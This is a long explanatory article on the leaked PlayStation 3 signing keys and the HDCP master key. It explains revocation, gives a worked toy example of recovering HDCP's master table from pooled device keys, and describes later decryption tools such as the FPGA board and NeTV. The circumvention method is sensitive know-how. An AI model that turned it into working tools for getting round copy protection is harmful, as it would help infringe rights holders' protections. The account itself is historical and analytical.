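# Leaked hardware root keys: the PlayStation 3 signing keys and the HDCP master key

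## What signing keys and master keys do, and what it takes to revoke one

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video sent through an HDMI cable, for instance from a disc player to a television. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted its master key online, and days later Intel, whose subsidiary licenses the system, confirmed that the key was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Within four months hackers had also calculated the private keys Sony used to sign software for its PlayStation 3 games console. One of them, George Hotz, published the most powerful of those keys on his website on 2 January 2011. Sony had by then sold over 41 million of the consoles, according to Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011).

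After the leaks, Intel and Sony still had their keys, but so did other people. Neither company could regain exclusive control just by generating a new key. The reason depends on what each type of key does.

### From one shared key to a chain of checks

The simplest sort of encryption, called symmetric encryption, uses the same number, or key, to scramble and unscramble data. A smartphone's storage is a good example. MIT's *Case Study* (2023), a set of course notes on iPhone security, starts with the obvious design of encrypting everything on the phone with a standard cipher called AES, then discusses where to keep the key. A thief could read a key kept in ordinary storage along with the data, and the owner's six-digit PIN is far too short to serve as the key itself. Recent iPhones therefore hold the key in a separate chip, the secure enclave, which makes it available only after somebody enters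 the right PIN.

With symmetric encryption, the secret key has to be stored inside the device that uses it, so designers try to hide it there. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, points out that a leaked key makes everything encrypted under it readable, including data from long before the leak. But a leak of the phone's key exposes the data on that phone only.

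Public-key cryptography uses two related numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one, provided the owner has used the mathematics properly. When a laptop sends an encrypted email, for example, the mail program generates a new symmetric key, encrypts the message with it, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt the symmetric key, and the sender's laptop never holds any secret belonging to the recipient.

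Digital signatures use a key pair differently. The private number is a signing key, which makes signatures, and the public number is a verification key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The signer's software first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint of fixed length, using a function designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature. A device that receives the file computes the hash again and uses the verification key to test whether the signature matches it. If even one character of the file has changed, the test fails.

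Sony signed every file it authorised for the PlayStation 3. Each console held a verification key, and a normally working console would not run a file without a valid signature.

Since the verification key can only check, it doesn't have to be secret. It does have to stay put. The HDCP specification, Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), has a table of which values need secrecy and which need protection against tampering. A device's own private keys need both. The licensing body's verification key needs only protection against tampering, and the specification prints it in full for anyone to read. Somebody who could overwrite it with a verification key of their own, though, could make the device accept whatever they chose to sign. (Sony did encrypt the verification key inside the PlayStation 3, but signatures don't depend on that.)

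A signature check is only as reliable as the program that performs it, so something has to check that program too. Devices usually do this with a chain of trust, a start-up sequence in which each program checks the next before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the chain for a phone. When the owner switches it on, the processor runs the boot ROM, start-up code that Apple fixes in the chip at manufacture and that no software update can alter. The boot ROM contains Apple's root verification key and uses it to check the signature on the next program, iBoot. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs and checks the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone stops and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it.

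Nothing checks the boot ROM, the first code the phone runs. Apple describes this code as "implicitly trusted". It can't be rewritten by software, because if Apple could rewrite it that way, an attacker might too. The key it relies on therefore stays in place for the life of the phone. Such a key is a root key, the first key in a device's checks, which nothing above it can replace or overrule. The PlayStation 3 had a similar chain, made of small programs called loaders.

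HDCP's master key is also the root of its system, but it doesn't sign anything. It is a secret 40-by-40 table of numbers from which the licensing body calculates a private key for every television, player or other device that its licensees build. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that two devices can agree on a shared encryption key only if both of their private keys came from the master key. A made-up private key produces the wrong shared key and the connection fails, so a successful connection serves as proof that both devices are licensed.

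### What revocation requires

Revoking a key means telling devices to stop accepting it. Barker and Barker stress that whoever revokes a key must notify everybody who relies on it, either by sending word out or by giving them somewhere to ask. This is a chore for a few hundred servers with administrators, but for a few million televisions it has to be designed in from the start. It requires a list or update that reaches the device, a device that obeys it, and a trusted key higher up that can authorise the change. HDCP, whose designers provided for all three, is a convenient example.

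Getting a revocation to a device is hard because, as NIST observes, much firmware (a device's system software) is permanently installed, and many devices rarely or never get an update in their lifetime. HDCP avoids this problem by sending the revocation list along with films. On a Windows PC, according to *OPM_SET_HDCP_SRM*, a Microsoft documentation page for programmers, the playback software passes the list to the video output, which checks the connected displays against it. However, a player that only plays old discs never gets a new list.

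In HDCP, the player checks the television at the other end of the cable against the revocation list and refuses it if it is listed. The specification requires manufacturers to build this check into their players. Revocation works only while the player runs the manufacturer's code. An owner who manages to replace that code can leave out the check, and the list then has no effect.

The authority comes from a signature. Every HDCP revocation list carries one from Digital Content Protection LLC, and the player tests it with the verification key that the specification prints. Without that test a prankster could black out perfectly good televisions by putting them on a home-made list, or rescue a revoked one by circulating an empty list. (A properly signed empty list does exist, as it happens. The specification includes one as a sample, which is presumably part of the reason why lists have version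 numbers, with higher numbers marking newer ones.)

Suppose somebody opens up a television and reads out its device key, the private key issued to that device. They could then build a box that poses as the television and captures the video. Each device also has a public 40-bit identifier, the key selection vector (KSV). To block the box, the licensing body adds the television's KSV to the revocation list, signs the list, and sends it out with new films. Players then refuse that KSV, which blocks the original television as well as the box. Every other television has a different device key and keeps working.

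If the master key leaks instead, whoever has it can choose a new identifier, calculate the matching private key, and have a device key as valid as any the licensing body issued. No revocation list contains the new key, and once the licensing body finds and blocks it, the attacker can make another. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, calling the blacklist "completely ineffective" against someone with the master secret. The list also can't hold every valid identifier. Any 40-bit string with exactly 20 ones is valid, which allows about 138 billion identifiers, but the length fields in the 2003 list format leave room for fewer than 3.4 million entries.

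The revocation mechanism still works after the HDCP master key leaks. The licensing body signs its revocation lists with a separate key, which the master key doesn't reveal, and players continue to obey them. But revoking a device key has no lasting effect, because anyone with the master key can generate another.

Revoking a signing key works differently. If the leaked key is in the middle of a chain of trust, the manufacturer can write an update that replaces the old verification key and sign it with a key from higher in the chain. Devices check that signature, accept the update, and from then on reject anything signed with the leaked key. If the leaked key is the root key, there is no higher key to sign the update. An order to stop accepting the root key would have to be signed with that same key, and the attacker can make such signatures too. Barker and Barker describe an equivalent problem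 for the authorities that vouch for keys on computer networks, where anyone who gets an authority's signing key can forge its revocation lists along with everything else it signs.

They advise that when a root key leaks, every user has to obtain and install a new trust anchor, the stored public key from which the checks begin. They say this usually involves physical procedures and is expensive. Strictly, then, "cannot be revoked" means that no message can revoke the key and somebody has to change each machine. This is possible on an ordinary computer, but where the manufacturer has fixed the verification key in a boot ROM, the new key can't be installed without replacing the chip.

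### The secret was never in the box

The keys that leaked in 2010 and 2011 were not extracted from inside a device, as the phone's storage key or a single television's device key would have to be.

Sony's lawyers wrote in their 2011 motion that the PlayStation 3 contained the key that verifies signatures, while Sony Computer Entertainment America kept the signing key and did not distribute it. The signing key was not in the console's hardware or code, or in the code of any authorised game, so hackers could not find it by reading the console's contents and had to calculate it.

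Televisions are a slightly less clear case because they do contain secrets derived from the master key. Digital Content Protection LLC's *About DCP* lists an identifier and 40 private 56-bit numbers for each device. The private numbers total 280 bytes. The master table has 1,600 such numbers, forty times as many, and no television held the whole table.

Millions of devices carry an instruction to trust whatever the secret produces. In the console, this instruction consists of a verification key and a rule about running files. In HDCP, it is part of the arithmetic, since a player carries on with any partner whose sum comes out right. Hiding things better inside the device protects a secret stored there, but it doesn't help once the secret behind this trust has leaked from somewhere else. The device still follows its instruction correctly, so it accepts whatever anyone with the leaked secret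 produces.

A manufacturer in this position can change the devices, if their design allows it, or have them reject everything that depends on the leaked key. The second option also blocks genuine products, because a signature proves only that its maker had the signing key and doesn't reliably show when it was made. Barker and Barker give the example of a message that arrives on day 1, signed with a key that leaks on day 15. A recipient who has kept the message since day 1 can still trust it, because they know it is older than the leak. A console reading a disc for the first time has no such record, so it can't tell from the signature whether a game was pressed in a factory in 2008 or forged last night.

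If a PlayStation 3 stopped accepting the old signatures, it would reject legitimate games as well as pirated ones, because discs already sold can't be signed again. Hundreds of titles were on sale in the United States by January 2011, mostly at $40 to $70 each. Revoking the HDCP master key would similarly mean rejecting every device key calculated from it, along with every television and disc player that Intel's licensees had built to use one of those keys.

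## How HDCP worked, and why 40 devices gave away its master key, 2000–2006

Intel designed HDCP and presented version 1.0 in February 2000. The system protects video only on the cable between a player and a screen. A film on a disc has its own encryption, which the player removes before it sends out the picture. HDCP encrypts the picture again to stop people from plugging a recorder into the player's output and getting a perfect digital copy. The first version covered DVI, a connector mostly for computers and monitors, and later versions added HDMI. Intel's licensing subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC, issues the keys to manufacturers.

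A player has to agree on a key with whatever television its owner plugs in, without the owner's help. Public-key cryptography can do this, but it needs a fair amount of circuitry. Crosby and colleagues learned from HDCP's designers that the whole system had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the elementary circuits that make up a chip. A circuit for RSA, a standard public-key method, took 18,000 gates on its own. The designers instead devised their own scheme, in which devices agree on a key using nothing harder than addition.

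### The handshake

Each device leaves the factory with a public KSV and a private vector of forty secret numbers. Under the first specification from Digital Content Protection LLC, a player connected to a television sends it the player's KSV and a new random number. The television replies with its own KSV, and the player checks that this KSV contains 20 ones and is not on the revocation list.

Each device then uses the other's KSV to select numbers from its own private vector. If the fifth bit of the KSV is a one, for example, the device selects the fifth number. Each device adds up its twenty selected numbers and keeps only the last 56 bits of the total. (This is the dot product of its private vector and the other device's KSV, modulo 2^56.) If both devices have genuine keys, they get the same result, which becomes their shared key.

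Neither device sends the shared key over the cable. Both run the key and the random number through a cipher, and the television returns 16 bits of the result for the player to compare with its own. A device with invented keys has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so the player repeats the comparison about every two seconds while the video runs.

The specification includes sample keys so that engineers can test their chips. In one example, the player and the television each add up a list of twenty numbers. The two lists have no numbers in common, but both sums are 5309c7d22fcecc, a 56-bit number in hexadecimal.

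The specification does not describe how the licensing body produces keys that fit together like this. The Swedish cryptographer Rolf Blom had published a very similar scheme in the early 1980s, and *A Key Set Cipher for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) lists HDCP as an application of that scheme. Blom's scheme also has a secret master table, which is symmetric, so the number in row 2, column 3 equals the one in row 3, column 2.

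*Key Management in Wireless Sensor Networks Using a Modified Blom Scheme* (2011) explains that users of Blom's scheme can't work out anyone else's keys by pooling their own, provided the group is small enough. A bigger table raises the number of conspirators the scheme can withstand, but every user then has to store more secret numbers. Each HDCP device stores 40 of these numbers, so breaking the system takes 40 conspirators.

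### A master table small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the master table had three rows and columns instead of forty, and the devices did their sums modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The licensing body chooses this symmetric table and keeps it secret:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 12 | 5 | 30 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 41 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 30 | 8 | 27 |

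To make a private vector, it adds together the rows that the device's KSV selects:

| Device | KSV | Rows added | Private vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1,0) | 1 and 2 | (17,46,38) |
| B | (0,1,1) | 2 and 3 | (35,49,35) |
| C | (1,0,1) | 1 and 3 | (42,13,57) |

Suppose A is a player and B is a television. B's KSV selects the second and third of A's numbers, so A computes 46 + 38 = 84. A's KSV selects the first and second of B's numbers, so B computes 35 + 49 = 84. Someone listening on the cable sees both KSVs but neither private vector, so they can't work out the sum.

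The two totals agree because the table is symmetric. A's total is the sum of the four entries where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 3, which are 5, 30, 41 and 8. B's total is the sum of the entries where rows 2 and 3 cross columns 1 and 2, which are the same four numbers. In the real system, each total is the sum of 400 entries of the master table.

Now suppose one person gets hold of all three private vectors. A and C together contain row 1 twice, row 2 once and row 3 once. B is row 2 plus row 3. Subtracting B from the sum of A and C therefore leaves twice row 1:

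(A + C − B)/2 = (24,10,60)/2 = (12,5,30)

Subtracting this row from A gives row 2, and subtracting it from C gives row 3. The attacker now has the licensing body's whole secret and can issue keys. A new device D with KSV (1,1,1) needs the sum of all three rows, (47,54,65). (D breaks the toy system's rule of two ones per KSV because A, B and C have used all the KSVs that obey it. The real system has billions of unused ones.) When D connects to B, it adds 54 and 65 to get 119, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 101. B adds all three of its own numbers and gets the same total and remainder, so it accepts D as a licensed device.

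### Why addition was fatal

Scott Crosby of Carnegie Mellon University noticed the problem in May 2001. In *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001), he wrote that he had examined the handshake because he was not qualified to judge the cipher. He acknowledged that he might have made a stupid mistake, but he had not, and in November he and four co-authors presented a full analysis.

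The specification doesn't describe how the licensing body generates keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that any method that works is equivalent to using a table. Their proof uses only the fact that any two genuine devices compute the same key. Suppose two devices' KSVs are added together, position by position, and so are their private vectors. A third device that applied the combined KSV would get the sum of the keys it shares with the two originals, and the combined private vector gives that same sum from the other side. Adding private vectors therefore always produces a working private vector for the added KSVs, however the licensing body made them. This means the relationship between KSVs and private vectors is linear, and a 40-by-40 table can represent any linear relationship between lists of forty numbers.

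The attacker then has to solve simultaneous equations like those taught in school, but more of them, which takes a desktop computer a few seconds. In *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, published by Princeton CITP in 2006, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten pointed to offline Diffie-Hellman as the obvious alternative. As in HDCP, two devices can each combine a private value with a public one and get the same key, but the combination isn't linear. An attacker can still write down the equations, but nobody knows a practical way to solve them.

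Forty devices are not always enough, because some of their KSVs may be redundant. If the attacker can produce a device's KSV by adding and subtracting KSVs already collected, that device's private vector adds no new information. Felten accidentally included this redundancy in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, where he explained the attack with four imaginary devices. Two of his four equations had the same sum as the other two, so the puzzle had no unique answer. A reader, Matt Mastracci, spotted the mistake, and Felten corrected it the next day. By then Mastracci had also programmed the attack on a small version of the system. His code, described in *HDCP Conspiracy Attack* (2006), recovered the master table and could then calculate any private key in milliseconds.

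To see how many real devices an attacker would need, Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of KSVs of each size. A set of 40 was enough with probability 0.295, a set of 42 with probability 0.773, 44 with 0.940, and 50 with 0.999. Devices give their KSVs to anything that connects to them, so an attacker can check whether a set will be enough before opening any of the devices.

Keith Irwin, who discovered the attack independently, estimated from a simulation that it would take about 73 randomly chosen devices to find 40 usable ones (*Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP*, 2001). This estimate is probably too high, since Crosby's team applied a stricter test and still found a 0.999 probability of success with 50 devices.

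Halving a number gives one answer modulo 101, as in the toy example, but has two possible answers modulo a power of two. Modulo 16, for instance, both 3 and 11 give 6 when doubled. Irwin calculated that an attacker would lose about four bits of each number to this ambiguity, leaving 16 candidates for a shared key, few enough to try by hand. Crosby and colleagues showed that a well-chosen set of devices avoids the problem. If the determinant of the 40 KSVs (a number calculated from the grid of ones and zeros) is divisible by 4 but not by 8, the attacker gets a table that produces a working private key for every valid KSV. The table may not match the licensing body's exactly, but devices could not detect the difference.

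### Getting hold of 40 keys

Crosby and colleagues suggested three ways to collect the private keys. An attacker could reverse-engineer 40 different software players, or break open 40 devices and read the keys from their chips. The simplest way was to buy them. Under the HDCP licence, a manufacturer could get 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each, which works out to $64 for 40.

A reader of Felten's blog objected that this was less simple than it sounded, because the buyer has to be a real company and sign confidentiality agreements. Those requirements would deter an honest manufacturer, but one employee with access to the keys could still leak them. The leaker wouldn't have to publish keys that the licensing body could trace because, as another reader pointed out, someone who had solved for the master table could generate 40 new keys and leak those instead.

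Irwin described a slower method that works without a licence and without opening a device. The key that a player and a television share has only 56 bits, and by 2001 people had already found 56-bit keys by trying every possibility. An attacker who recorded a few seconds of video could find the shared key the same way. Repeating this for 40 devices, with 40 partners each, takes 1,600 searches. Irwin concluded that HDCP might last a few years, perhaps just long enough for everyone to be locked into it.

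### Why the revocation list and signatures didn't help

Digital Content Protection LLC designed its revocation list on the assumption that a leaked device key affects only one device. (The licence also allowed it to blacklist a KSV at the request of the US National Security Agency, according to Crosby and colleagues.)

Because HDCP was linear, a leaked key helped an attacker work out the others. Blacklisting a television did not make its private vector any less useful for recovering the master table, which is why Irwin called the blacklist "virtually useless." In his May note, Crosby estimated that each additional independent leak would roughly double the number of keys an attacker could forge, until the fortieth allowed the attacker to forge any key. He suggested revoking whole families of related KSVs at once or issuing no more than 39 KSVs in total, though the system was meant for millions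 of televisions.

An attacker with the complete table can get past the blacklist by inventing new KSVs, but a pirate box doesn't even need a KSV of its own. HDCP doesn't require a player to check whether the television's KSV matches its own. A box containing the master table could therefore read the KSV of whatever player it is plugged into, send it back, and calculate the matching private vector. Crosby and colleagues called this parroting. No blacklist entry can stop such a box on every player, because it shows each player a different KSV. Parroting works only if players and televisions get their keys from the same symmetric table, but the rest of the attack works even if they don't.

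Crosby and colleagues found that it would accomplish very little for the licensing body to sign every KSV and for players to reject unsigned ones. Signatures would stop an attacker from inventing new devices, but there would still be millions of genuine ones to copy. A pirate box could copy the signed KSV of a genuine television and calculate the matching private vector from the master table, without anyone having to open that television. The box could also parrot the player's own KSV and signature back to it. Genuine devices would still send their KSVs over the cable, where an eavesdropper with the master table could read them, calculate the private vectors and decrypt the video.

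### The warnings, 2001 to 2006

Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had worked on the Twofish cipher, found the weakness in the summer of 2001. He wrote in *Censorship in action* (Ferguson, 2001) that an experienced computer specialist could recover the master key in about two weeks with four computers and 50 HDCP displays. Finding the weakness had taken him little effort; he said, "I was just reading it and it broke."

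Ferguson wrote a paper about it but decided not to publish. The DMCA bans the supply of tools for getting round copy protection, and an American lawyer had told him that his paper might count as one, even if he published it in the Netherlands. He knew that in July US authorities had arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, over software written in Russia, and that the recording industry had threatened Felten over a paper on music protection. *Declaration of Niels Ferguson* (2001), a statement for the lawsuit Felten brought over that threat, contains the email in which Ferguson told the chair of a workshop in Philadelphia that he would not submit the paper. He stressed that Intel had not threatened him, but said that a film studio or a prosecutor might.

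Crosby's group presented the same attack at the same workshop on 5 November. In their paper, they thanked Intel and Digital Content Protection LLC for helpful comments, so those two companies at least don't seem to have been hostile. Irwin had also thanked both companies for publishing the specification so that outsiders could examine it.

Ferguson expected his silence to cost the industry money. He argued that the industry would build HDCP into every device instead of fixing it, and that someone else would then repeat his work and perhaps post the master key on the internet. Someone did post the key in 2010. But the industry can't have kept using HDCP because it was unaware of the flaw, since Crosby and Irwin had both explained it publicly by the end of 2001.

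Monitors with HDCP were not yet on sale when Ferguson announced his result in August 2001, IT World Canada reported, so it would have been a convenient time to change course. *Dutch crypto whiz broke dig-vid scheme* (McCullagh, 2001) quoted press coverage in which a JVC product specialist said that nobody could break HDCP, because only high-definition sets would contain the decoder and hackers couldn't use a PC. But everyone who bought a set would have the decoder and its keys at home.

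Deployment of HDCP went ahead, but slowly. The US Federal Communications Commission approved it for digital outputs in August 2004, and in January 2005 a European industry association required it for televisions with the "HD ready" label. In February 2006, John Gilmore's *HDCP support in PCs is nonexistent now?* (Gilmore, 2006) passed on a report that none of the PC graphics cards advertised with HDCP worked with it, apparently because they lacked a chip to hold the keys. Two months later, Felten began a series of posts on the subject with *HDMI and Output Control* (Felten, 2006), which started from MovieBeam, a $200 box for renting films that sent its sharpest picture only through HDMI. As far as he could tell, the 2001 paper had not changed Hollywood's plans.

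### Was it reasonable to carry on?

In Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, Felten tried to explain the decision. His readers, several of whom had worked on similar systems, argued with him at length, and their discussion produced a good case for carrying on.

One argument was that HDCP protected something few pirates wanted. As Felten acknowledged, no affordable equipment in 2006 could record uncompressed high-definition video, because the data arrived too fast. A reader put the price of a suitable professional encoder at $25,000 or more, and the pirate would then have to compress the film again, losing some quality. Attacking the encryption on the disc seemed a better option. If other protections were already weaker, there was little reason to spend money on HDCP.

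A sound design would also have cost more. Crosby and colleagues estimated that it would need just under 30,000 gates, three times the budget of 10,000. Felten thought 10,000 gates might cost as much as $100, though perhaps much less, so the stronger version could have added up to $200 to the cost of each device. A reader who built chips found this absurd, because his chips had over a million gates and cost less than $50. At his prices, the extra 20,000 gates would cost under a dollar. His figure is more believable for 2006, although gates cost more when Intel designed the system. But even a dollar per television adds up for a manufacturer, and the benefit goes to film studios. One reader also objected that, as a customer, he had no reason to pay for stronger restrictions on himself.

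The legal argument was probably the strongest. To build a compatible player or television, a company needs keys, and to get them it must sign a licence that restricts what the device can do. Anyone who instead sells a device that gets round the encryption risks a lawsuit under the DMCA. Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in the comments that the law protects weak encryption as well as strong. It doesn't protect a simple "do not copy" marker, because Congress had written into the DMCA that manufacturers needn't respond to such markers. The industry therefore needed some encryption early on, but it didn't have to be good. Felten called HDCP "a hook on which to hang lawsuits". On this view, a leak of the master key would leave the most valuable part of the system intact, because anyone selling an unlicensed device could still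 be sued.

Felten and EFF were more critical, concluding from the same facts that buyers were paying for extra circuitry that gave a player and a television one more way to be incompatible. One of Felten's readers had bought a 24-inch monitor for high-definition television and got the message "encryption not supported". EFF's *DMCA Encourages Bad Security* (2006) blamed the law for rewarding cheap and weak protection. Another reader suggested that if the goal was legal control, a patented signal format would have been cheaper than encryption. Von Lohmann replied that companies did use patents this way, but that the DMCA was easier because a competitor can design around a patent.

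It isn't certain that anyone chose the weak design on purpose. Felten thought so but admitted he had no proof. Crosby's paper credits Intel and Digital Content Protection LLC with pointing out Blom's work, which discusses the danger of users pooling their keys. The companies therefore knew about the danger by late 2001, but they may not have known about it when they designed the system. A security engineer offered a more ordinary explanation by imagining a meeting. The cryptographer asks for 30,000 gates for a design that would take three million years to break, and the project manager allows 10,000, reasoning that one million years is still plenty. Felten replied that managers who really cared about security would have listened when the engineers protested.

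Another defence was that every system of this kind fails in the end, because the keys sit in devices that customers own and can take apart. Slashdot's *HDCP Encryption Cracked, Details Unreleased Due to DMCA* has a version of this debate from 2001. One reader thought HDCP would still prevent casual copying even if a determined attacker could break it, and a reply pointed out that only one person had to recover the master key before others could mass-produce descramblers. HDCP was unusual in that somebody who opened 40 televisions would have the keys of every television, including those not yet built, whereas a design like the one Felten proposed would have exposed only the keys of those 40, which the licensing body could blacklist.

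This makes the timing hard to defend, even if the original decision was sensible. In 2001, a better handshake would have required a new specification and larger chips in products that weren't yet on sale. By 2006, it would also have left televisions already sold unable to show protected video from new players, unless those players still accepted the old handshake. In April 2006, Felten wrote that publication of the master key was virtually certain within the next few years, and it was published four years and five months later.

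## The HDCP master key is published, and what came of it, 2010 to today

On Monday 13 September 2010, the date given in BGR's *Intel*, somebody posted a table of numbers on Pastebin, a website where anyone can publish text anonymously. The poster labeled the table the HDCP master key and included brief instructions for turning it into private keys for players and televisions. TechSpot reported that a link on Twitter spread the post.

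According to those instructions, a player's private key is the sum of the rows that its KSV selects, while a television's is the sum of the columns that its own KSV selects. The real table therefore doesn't have to be symmetric like Blom's, and the published one isn't. A player and a television still agree on a key because both add up the same entries, the ones where the player's rows cross the television's columns.

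Outsiders could test the table only against something the licensing body had made, because any 40-by-40 table, even a random one, produces keys that match one another. Somebody who had extracted a private key from a real player could calculate the same key from the table and compare the two. Anyone else could load a calculated key into a circuit board that posed as a television and plug it into a shop-bought player, which would almost certainly reject a false key. In the thread *HDCP Master key just cracked?* on the video forum Doom9, a member asked on 17 September 2010 how to validate the key and quoted the answer Intel had given the day before.

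Intel could check the published table more easily, since its subsidiary issues the genuine keys. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop said in Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* that the company had calculated device keys from the table and found that they worked with real ones.

### Where the key came from

Intel didn't know who had posted the table. Waldrop said the company was investigating how somebody might have obtained it or worked it out, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Crosby and colleagues had shown nine years earlier that the table could be worked out without stealing it, although the headline describes a theft.

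In December 2024, two hackers called segher and Wanda claimed responsibility at the Chaos Communication Congress (38C3), a large hacker conference in Germany. Their slide deck, *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), describes events close to those the 2001 papers predicted. The work began when segher found an HDCP key pair in a firmware update. Other updates contained more, but the two hackers found at most nine in total and needed at least forty. They thought about buying Mac laptops, but couldn't easily get the keys out of them.

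Wanda was then studying Nvidia graphics chips for a project to write free drivers. A few older models had a flaw in the security processor that guarded their HDCP keys. The secret that unlocked those keys was the same in every chip, so whoever broke one could read the keys on all of them. Nvidia had fixed the flaw in its next generation of chips, so the group needed old ones. A colleague known as Bushing bought about 45 suitable cards from Newegg, an online shop. The group later returned the cards, and the shop refunded their price on the day of return. That price must have risen, because the group made money on the attack.

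This gave them more than 50 keys, which by Crosby and colleagues' figures is almost always enough, and they used linear algebra to work out the table. Many different tables produce equally good keys, so segher filled the undetermined parts with random numbers to stop Intel from working out which devices the keys had come from. After WikiLeaks turned down the table, the group posted it on Pastebin.

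This account comes from the group itself, fourteen years later, and Intel never announced what its investigation found. But the account fits the mathematics, and segher has a record of this kind of work. The 38C3 speaker page *segher* describes a member of the hacker group fail0verflow who found the mistake that exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 signing keys. If the group's account and the speaker page are both accurate, segher contributed to both leaks.

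### A dead letter, or a costly chip?

On the day Intel confirmed the key was genuine, Felten wrote on Princeton CITP's blog that HDCP was "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned." It could no longer keep video secret or prove that a device was licensed. But he expected consumers to notice very little, because big manufacturers would keep buying licences. He thought HDCP had always been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market."

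Intel didn't deny that the key worked. Waldrop argued that using it meant making a computer chip. He called this "a difficult and costly thing to do" (Yam, *Intel Confirms That HDCP Master Key is Cracked*), and told Dark Reading that Intel didn't believe the key could be used in software. In any case, several hundred licensees would carry on using HDCP, and Intel could use the DMCA against anyone who sold a device to get round it.

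The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) quoted a similar assessment in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*. When hackers broke DVD encryption in 1999, the result was a small program that anybody could download. HDCP needed custom hardware, so the report he quoted said the danger to Hollywood came from "shady hardware makers, perhaps in China." Within forty minutes, two of his readers had separately suggested getting round this with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure by loading a file. One estimated that a custom chip costs $30 million to develop on average, and that an FPGA card for HDCP would cost $300 to $500.

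### Software and a cheap circuit board

Intel's claim about software was the first to be challenged. On 29 September, Forno (2010) circulated the release of a free program that carried out HDCP's encryption on an ordinary computer, in a mailing-list message titled *HDCP Encryption/Decryption Code*. Mikhail Rubnich and Rob Johnson, one of Crosby's co-authors in 2001, wrote the program. HDCP's cipher works on individual bits, which suits hardware but is very slow in ordinary software, so their program processed many bits in parallel.

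*HDCP Encryption/Decryption Code Released*, rtj's announcement on Slashdot, reported a speed of about 180 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels on one 2.33 GHz Intel processor, or 55 million pixels a second. Full high-definition video at 30 frames a second needs 62 million, so a single core fell slightly short, but the program could share the work among several. Waldrop was still partly right, since a computer needs some hardware to get the signal off the cable.

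Tim Güneysu, a professor of secure hardware at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, and Benno Lomb, a final-year student there, took Intel's remark about costly chips as a challenge. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011) describes how they programmed a ready-made FPGA board with HDMI sockets, Digilent's Atlys, to handle all of HDCP's cryptography as well as the video processing. The board sat between a Blu-ray player and a television, and neither detected it. It decrypted the video and sent it unprotected to a screen.

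Reports of the cost differ. The university's press release, *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (König, 2011), puts the materials at about 200 euros. The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* gives a little over $200, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit* gives $349 for the board, or $199 for academic buyers. At the exchange rate of the time, those prices were roughly 260 and 150 euros. A university would presumably have paid the lower price, and cables, delivery and tax could account for the rest of the 200 euros. A hobbyist would have paid the full $349, which is far less than $30 million.

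Intel was wrong that an attacker would have to make a chip, because FPGA manufacturers already sold chips that could do the job. The skill was harder to find than the hardware, but a student had done the work as a degree project. Once somebody publishes a working FPGA design, other people can load it without understanding it.

### The NeTV, which used the key without decrypting anything

In 2011 Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who goes by "bunnie", built NeTV, a small box that connects between a player and a television and puts a web page on top of the picture. A viewer could, for example, watch a political debate with Twitter messages running across it. Combining two pictures normally involves decrypting both, and Huang complained that the licensing body was very reluctant to give keys to anyone building this kind of equipment. His bunnie studios paper, *Implementation of MITM Attack on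 HDCP-Secured Links*, describes how he built NeTV without the licensing body's permission.

The NeTV first has to work out the key the player and television share. The two devices exchange their KSVs over a slow pair of wires in the HDMI cable, and the NeTV records both KSVs and the player's random number. Its processor then calculates both private keys from the master table and combines them with the KSVs to get the shared key.

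Sometimes this calculation finishes too late for the handshake in progress. But a particular player and television get the same shared key every time they connect, so the NeTV stores it. If the owner plugs in a different television, the NeTV calculates the new key and breaks the connection for 150 milliseconds, which makes the devices repeat the handshake.

With the shared key and the random number, the NeTV can run the HDCP cipher in step with the player and the television. HDCP encrypts each pixel separately, and a television doesn't check whether anyone has changed a pixel on the way. Strict checking would be impractical because cheap HDMI cables cause a lot of errors. Huang pointed out that viewers probably wouldn't notice one wrong bit in 10,000.

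The NeTV can therefore replace individual pixels. Wherever the web page is a particular shade of pink, which stands for transparent, the NeTV passes on the film's pixel, still encrypted. Wherever the page is any other colour, the NeTV encrypts that colour and sends it instead. The television decrypts every pixel in the same way and shows the film with text over it.

Huang accepted some awkward limits so that the NeTV would never decrypt the film. Its text can't be half-transparent, because mixing the text's colour with the film's would require decrypting the film. The NeTV also can't start an HDCP connection by itself, because it needs KSVs from two genuine devices. Huang presented this as evidence that the owner had already paid for licensed equipment.

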